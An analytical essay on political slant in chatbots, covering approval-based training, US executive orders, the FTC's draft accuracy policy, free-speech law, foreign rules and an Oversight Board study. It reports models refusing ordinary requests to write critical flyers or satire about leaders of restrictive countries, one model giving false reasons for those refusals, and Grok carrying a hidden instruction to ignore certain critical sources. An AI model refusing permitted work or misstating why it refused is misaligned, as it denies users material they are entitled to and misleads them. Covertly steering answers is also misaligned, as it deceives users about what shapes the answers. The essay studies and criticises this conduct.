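People can approve of a wrong answer. Suppose a model's answer about the death penalty presents both sides well, and supporters and opponents each give it 0.70. The model then adds the National Research Council's finding that the evidence on deterrence is weak. Supporters' approval drops to 0.62 and opponents' stays at 0.70. The new answer is more informative, but the original dominates it on approval. A developer that trained its model for maximum equal approval would be training it to leave the finding out.

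Stray and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing disputes about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and avoiding purely factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. They also suggest that requiring opponents' approval will discourage false claims, since opponents have a reason to object to them. That should work when opponents know a claim is false, but it won't help when both sides believe the same falsehood or when the truth is unwelcome to everyone.

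The other measures have the same weakness. An AI grader that looks for equal depth and evidence can mark a model down for giving weaker support to a claim that has weaker support. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the Post's test conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights, so a model might need to distort the facts to present them as equally sound. This objection doesn't justify a one-sided answer about the electoral college, where the dispute is mostly about values. But two models with the same slant score could deserve different verdicts if one left out a reasonable argument and the other left out a false claim.

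Hall accepts that what readers consider neutral may not be correct, and that facts or principles may sometimes have to outweigh readers' perceptions of slant. A developer therefore has to test accuracy separately and decide which facts an answer should include even if one side likes the answer less as a result.

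## Whether governments may enforce neutrality or accuracy

A government that wants chatbots to be neutral or accurate has to decide what those words mean and who will check. The United States has set conditions on the models that federal agencies buy. It has also proposed treating a hidden slant as consumer deception, which would affect chatbots sold to any buyer.

### The government as a customer

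On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles for the language models that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that it should be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of dogmas such as diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into the model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

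The neutrality rule is general, but its only named example of a dogma comes from the left, so a vendor has more reason to worry about seeming progressive than seeming conservative.

The order also said that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private marketplace. But as a buyer, the government can reasonably ask for a neutral research assistant, much as ministers expect neutral civil servants. That request could still affect the public if a company changed its main model to avoid maintaining a separate one for the government.

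In guidance issued on 11 December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies' spending, told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts. Agencies are also to collect basic documents from vendors, such as the acceptable use rules and a summary of how the vendor built and tested the model. Users must also have a way to report bad answers. The guidance keeps the exception for slant that a user requests, so an official preparing for a hostile hearing can ask the model for the strongest case against their own agency's policy.

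Trump signed Executive Order 14365 the same day. It targets state laws and directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, to explain how the ban on deceptive business practices applies to AI models. The order's main example was a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems. The order said the law could "force AI models to produce false results", according to *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter. Colorado has since revised the law, which concerns decisions such as hiring and lending more than what a chatbot writes about politics.

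The FTC published its draft, the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 1 July and took comments until the end of the month. On 31 August, the official record still listed it as a proposal, with no corrections. *Ctrl Alt Deceive*, by the law firm BCLP, says that policy statements are the least binding of the FTC's tools and that the agency hadn't previously asked for public comments on one. Even a final version would create no new offence, but companies would have good reason to pay attention to it because it would show what the FTC was prepared to sue over.

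### How a hidden slant could count as deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's usual test, a company deceives people if it says, omits or does something that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning something likely to affect their decisions about the product. The draft applies this test to AI in four steps:

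1. Companies promise accuracy, openly or by implication. They market their systems as problem-solving tools, which the FTC takes to imply that the systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow.
2. Consumers rely on the promise. The FTC cites one developer's finding that people accept answers without further fact-checking over 90% of the time, according to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*.
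3. Secret steering breaks the promise. The draft's example is a company that trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions in order to correct "historical injustices". It doesn't matter whether the company acts from conviction, gives in to public pressure or is trying to obey a state law.
4. Disclosure can prevent the deception. If a company makes clear that its model puts some other aim ahead of what users would expect, they are no longer misled.

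The disclosure has to be prominent and persistent enough to change what people expect. A sentence buried in the terms of service wouldn't do, and neither would a one-time notice that later advertising contradicted. Ordinary mistakes caused by the technology's limits, known as hallucinations, don't count as deception, but misrepresenting how often they happen could.

Suppose a company advertises a chatbot as an objective research tool but secretly trains it to play down evidence that rent control reduces the housing supply. Under the draft, the company has probably deceived its users, even if it wants to help tenants. It could keep the same model and stay within the law by displaying a clear notice that the chatbot argues from a tenants' point of view.

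The draft also claims that federal law overrides state laws that require companies to deceive consumers. When the FTC (2026) announced the draft, it said Colorado appeared to be coercing companies into changing their models' output to advance the state's ideological goals.

### The case for enforcement

A company shouldn't be able to lie about its product just because the product generates text. Sayyed (2026), in comments to the FTC, agrees that AI has no exemption from Section 5 and cites earlier cases against DoNotPay, IntelliVision, Evolv Technologies and Workado. DoNotPay advertised a "robot lawyer". Workado claimed that its software could detect AI-written text with 98% accuracy, but the FTC said that tests found only 53% accuracy on general text.

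The FTC can sometimes police a company's claim that its product is unbiased, as it did with IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software. IntelliVision said its software had no gender or racial bias, and the FTC alleged that the company lacked the evidence for this claim. Anyone can test such a claim by comparing error rates for men and women or for different racial groups.

Consumers also can't avoid a slant they don't notice. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, makes this argument in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), saying that the integrity of AI systems has become a consumer protection issue because people increasingly get information through them.

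The draft would also let a developer take sides as long as it said so. A socialist chatbot and a Catholic one could both comply, which makes the draft much less restrictive than a law requiring every model to be neutral.

Grok had a hidden instruction to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, even though xAI said that Grok sought the truth. This comes close to what the draft describes. xAI blamed an employee, so the FTC would still have had to consider whether the company itself had steered the model. But users would have had a reasonable complaint whatever their politics.

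### The objection that the state would decide what is true

CyberScoop reported opposition to the draft from across the political spectrum. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an online civil liberties group, argue that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. Free-market groups, including the R Street Institute (2026) and the Cato Institute, also filed comments. Cato accepts that state AI laws can be a problem but warns that federal policies may also raise free speech concerns.

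*Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026), from a technology policy think tank, gives the most detailed version of this objection. It argues that the FTC can't police claims of accuracy and objectivity without policing accuracy and objectivity themselves. In 2004, the activist group MoveOn.org asked the agency to investigate whether Fox News' slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive. The FTC's Republican chairman, Timothy Muris, declined because the agency would have had to evaluate the content of the news. Encyclopedias made grander promises than chatbot companies do. The Encyclopedia Americana, for example, promised readers "scholarly impartiality" without political or religious bias, but the FTC pursued encyclopedia publishers only over their sales practices.

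Szóka and colleagues accept that the FTC can act against specific, checkable claims in advertisements. In a case against Agora Financial, which sold a book on type 2 diabetes, a federal court refused to judge the book's medical theories but found two misrepresentations in its advertising that the FTC could act on.

The same distinction would work for chatbots, because the FTC can check some promises without judging any answer. xAI has promised to publish Grok's system prompts. If it published one prompt and secretly used another, an investigator could compare the two texts without deciding whether Musk spreads misinformation. But to find that a company had broken a promise to be objective about abortion, the FTC would need its own standard of objectivity. The agency would have a stronger case for enforcing promises about what companies do than promises about how fair their chatbots' answers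 are.

The draft has no such limit. A footnote quoted by Szóka and colleagues says the line between bias and its absence may be hard to draw, but counts "forcing an AI system to prioritize a singular ideological objective over all else" as bias. Few developers do anything that crude, so the footnote gives little guidance on ordinary cases. A cautious company might respond by avoiding whatever the current administration seems likely to call ideological. A future administration could apply the same policy to conservative chatbots.

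### What "accurate" means when people disagree about values

The FTC's theory works best for factual questions. A question like "should abortion be legal?" has no accurate answer against which the agency could check a model's reply. Arnold & Porter expects companies to complain that the draft doesn't clearly define accuracy, objectivity, ideological objectives or "best output", and that general-purpose systems also have to balance accuracy with safety and helpfulness.

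ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), from another law firm, argues that the FTC misunderstands how companies build these systems. The draft treats steering as a departure from what a model would otherwise do, but developers have to train a model before it can answer questions. They steer it whether they train it to survey the arguments about abortion or to endorse the side with the better case. The FTC would therefore have to work out which kind of steering users expect. Hall and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans both liked neutral answers best. That gives the agency some support, though users' preference for neutral answers doesn't show that developers promised them.

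Civil rights groups have a different complaint about the word "accuracy". The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), which eight other organisations signed, asks the FTC to withdraw the draft. Rozen and Godoy (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, that companies could break the law by training chatbots to avoid discriminatory responses.

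The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) replies in *AI Policy Statement; Matter No. P264200* (2026) that rejecting job applicants for their race is conduct, not speech, so a law against it doesn't force anyone to express a falsehood. It adds that an unregulated system isn't necessarily more accurate. A LinkedIn algorithm, for instance, favoured men because they searched for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. Even according to the draft, reasonable consumers don't expect output that is clearly outside the US First Amendment's protection of free speech, so the ACLU argues that they don't expect illegal discrimination either.

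This is a strong reply when a model screens job applicants. It is weaker when a chatbot answers questions about crime rates or the causes of the gender pay gap, because those answers are speech. A developer that made the model withhold accurate figures to avoid offending people would be closer to what the FTC describes.

### Whether choosing what a model says is protected speech

Courts have long held that the First Amendment also bars the government from ordering a newspaper to print replies from politicians the paper has criticised, even to give readers a more balanced debate. The ACLU argues that developers make similar editorial choices when they write rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, about what their models should discuss and which sources they should use.

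The leading recent case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how large social media companies could remove or demote posts, partly because state politicians believed the companies were suppressing conservatives. The Supreme Court sent the cases back because the lower courts hadn't examined everything the laws covered. But a majority explained that a company engages in expressive activity when it selects and orders posts according to its own standards. The majority said that wanting a better balance of opinions didn't justify Texas's interference, because it is "no job for government" to "un-bias" private expression.

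At first, that reasoning seems to extend easily from ranking to generated text. If Facebook expresses something by ranking someone's post about abortion lower in a feed, then OpenAI seems to express at least as much when ChatGPT writes its own paragraph on the subject. OpenAI's written standards also apply to every user, like the content rules the Court discussed.

But the Court was talking about choices that people had made and software carried out. It did not decide how to treat feeds that respond only to how users behave online, giving them whatever they seem to want. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company that let an AI tool decide which posts were hateful would have made an expressive choice at all. Justice Samuel Alito raised similar doubts about algorithms whose decisions even their programmers can't explain. These doubts apply to chatbots too, because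 nobody at OpenAI chooses most of ChatGPT's sentences and preference training rewards whatever raters like.

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida considered whether a chatbot's words are speech under the First Amendment. The mother of a teenager who had died by suicide was suing Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' words. The judge said she wasn't prepared, at that early stage, to hold that they were speech, which left the issue open even for that company.

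First Amendment protection probably depends on which part of a developer's work the government tries to control. A written rule that a model should survey both sides of the abortion debate is a recognisable editorial decision. An unplanned habit of agreeing with each user, like the one Timoneda found in GPT-5.5, looks more like the feeds that the Court declined to address. The International Center for Law & Economics similarly argues that the First Amendment protects developers' editorial discretion "to varying degrees".

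Users also have rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. The Court relied on the rights of the Americans who wanted to read it. A similar argument could protect someone who wants an AI model's opinion on abortion, even if the model has no rights and its developer didn't choose the words.

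The FTC would probably respond that it is regulating misleading sales claims, which get less protection than other speech. That defence is reasonable when the claim is specific. When the only claim is a general impression that chatbots are useful and accurate, punishing that claim is nearly the same as punishing the slant.

Even disclosure requirements have constitutional limits. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The ACLU cites that case to argue that the FTC can't force companies to give their views on politically charged subjects. Requiring a company to publish an existing system prompt should be easier to defend than requiring it to describe its model as ideological, because publishing the prompt wouldn't force the company to accept the government's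 description of its choices.

Winning this argument could hurt companies in other cases. A developer that tells one court that its chatbot's answers are the company's own protected speech will find it harder to tell another that it isn't responsible for a false and damaging answer about a real person.

### Europe and China

European Union law doesn't require chatbots to be politically neutral. The AI Act bans some manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, and it classes systems as high-risk if their makers intend them to influence how people vote. It also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks to society. The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to do the same for risks to elections, public debate and freedom of expression. These laws mostly regulate how companies manage risk, but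 a regulator that decides whether a company has done enough can still pressure the company over its product's output.

The Dutch data protection authority took a narrower approach before the October 2025 general election. It compared four chatbots with two established voting quizzes and warned people not to use chatbots for voting advice. In 56% of cases, the chatbots put either Geert Wilders' Party for Freedom or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA first, and one chatbot did so more than 80% of the time. The chatbots hardly ever recommended some other parties, even to users whose views matched those parties' positions exactly. The regulator called on the companies to stop their chatbots from being used for voting advice.

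This test avoids much of the objection to the FTC's draft. A voter who agrees with the Christian Democrats on every question has a clear match, so the regulator could show that the chatbots matched voters badly without deciding which party was best or where the political centre was. The same method wouldn't work for a question like "Should abortion be legal?"

China's rules for public AI services, in force since August 2023, regulate viewpoints. Generated content must uphold "core socialist values" and must not incite people to overthrow the socialist system or undermine national unity. Providers must also take steps to make the content more accurate and reliable. A 2024 technical standard requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the test questions that are forbidden and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A user therefore gets a chatbot that discusses most subjects, but the state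 controls what it says about the government.

The FTC's draft is far less restrictive than China's rules. It would allow any viewpoint that a company disclosed, and American courts could overrule the agency. But China's rules show that a legal duty to be accurate gives little protection when the government also decides which facts people may discuss.

### Whether foreign speech laws already affect chatbots

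Government restrictions may affect users in other countries even if no one enforces them there. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested this with ten models from six companies. One model came from Meta, which created the Board to review its decisions about what people may post.

In March 2026, the Board gave each model seven requests about leaders and institutions in ten places. It classed Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey as restrictive, because they actively enforce laws against criticising those in power, and Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States as permissive. Two requests asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and two involved violence. The researchers made every request five times, in English, from an Australian internet address, and collected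 13,524 responses.

On average, the models refused 34% of requests for critical material about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones, but the rates differed greatly between models.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
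| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a flyer against Donald Trump and one against King Charles all five times, but never wrote one against Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand or the Saudi crown prince. It also gave false reasons for refusing. It once refused to criticise Turkey's president by claiming that its rule applied to every political figure "regardless of country". Gemini 3 Pro often mentioned laws against insulting the monarch when it refused requests about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia.

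The difference didn't extend to every kind of request. For both groups of governments, the models refused 41% of requests for opinions and more than 90% of requests involving violence. When they did give opinions, they were more likely to say that people should support the permissive governments and more likely to advise against protesting the restrictive ones, often because protesters might face danger or arrest.

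That concern may also explain some of the refused flyers. The request began by saying there was a protest in Thailand, for example, so a model could reasonably have guessed that the user was there and might go to prison for handing out the flyer. The Australian internet address wouldn't necessarily have ruled that out. But a warning about the law would have protected such a user and still let them decide.

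Local law also doesn't predict the refusals well. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer requested against Turkey's president, although Turkey prosecutes people for insulting him. Taiwan has strong protections for free speech, yet Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% of requests for material critical of it, compared with 47.5% for the other permissive places. The models may have learned that certain countries are sensitive without learning anything specific about their laws.

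The Oversight Board says it can't determine the cause, which could be the training data, later training, deliberate restrictions or a combination. It chose the ten places itself and tested the underlying models, not the apps most people use, so the percentages don't describe what ordinary users experience.

A separate study gives some evidence that training data plays a part. University researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy, according to the Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026). It said in English that China isn't generally considered one, but in Chinese it said the answer depended on how you define democracy. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots, but they expect governments to try.

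*Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert 2026) contrasts the FTC's speculation about dishonest companies with the real problem the Board found. The FTC's reasoning could apply to that problem, since a user in Brisbane would hardly expect Thai law to affect a limerick. But the draft covers only deliberate steering, so it wouldn't apply to a model that learned its caution from the training data.

The Board wants companies to publish the government requests they receive and to tell users when a legal restriction has affected an answer. A company can disclose only the influences it knows about. To find the others, it would have to run tests like the Board's before each release, checking whether its model treats leaders who punish criticism differently from leaders who tolerate it.
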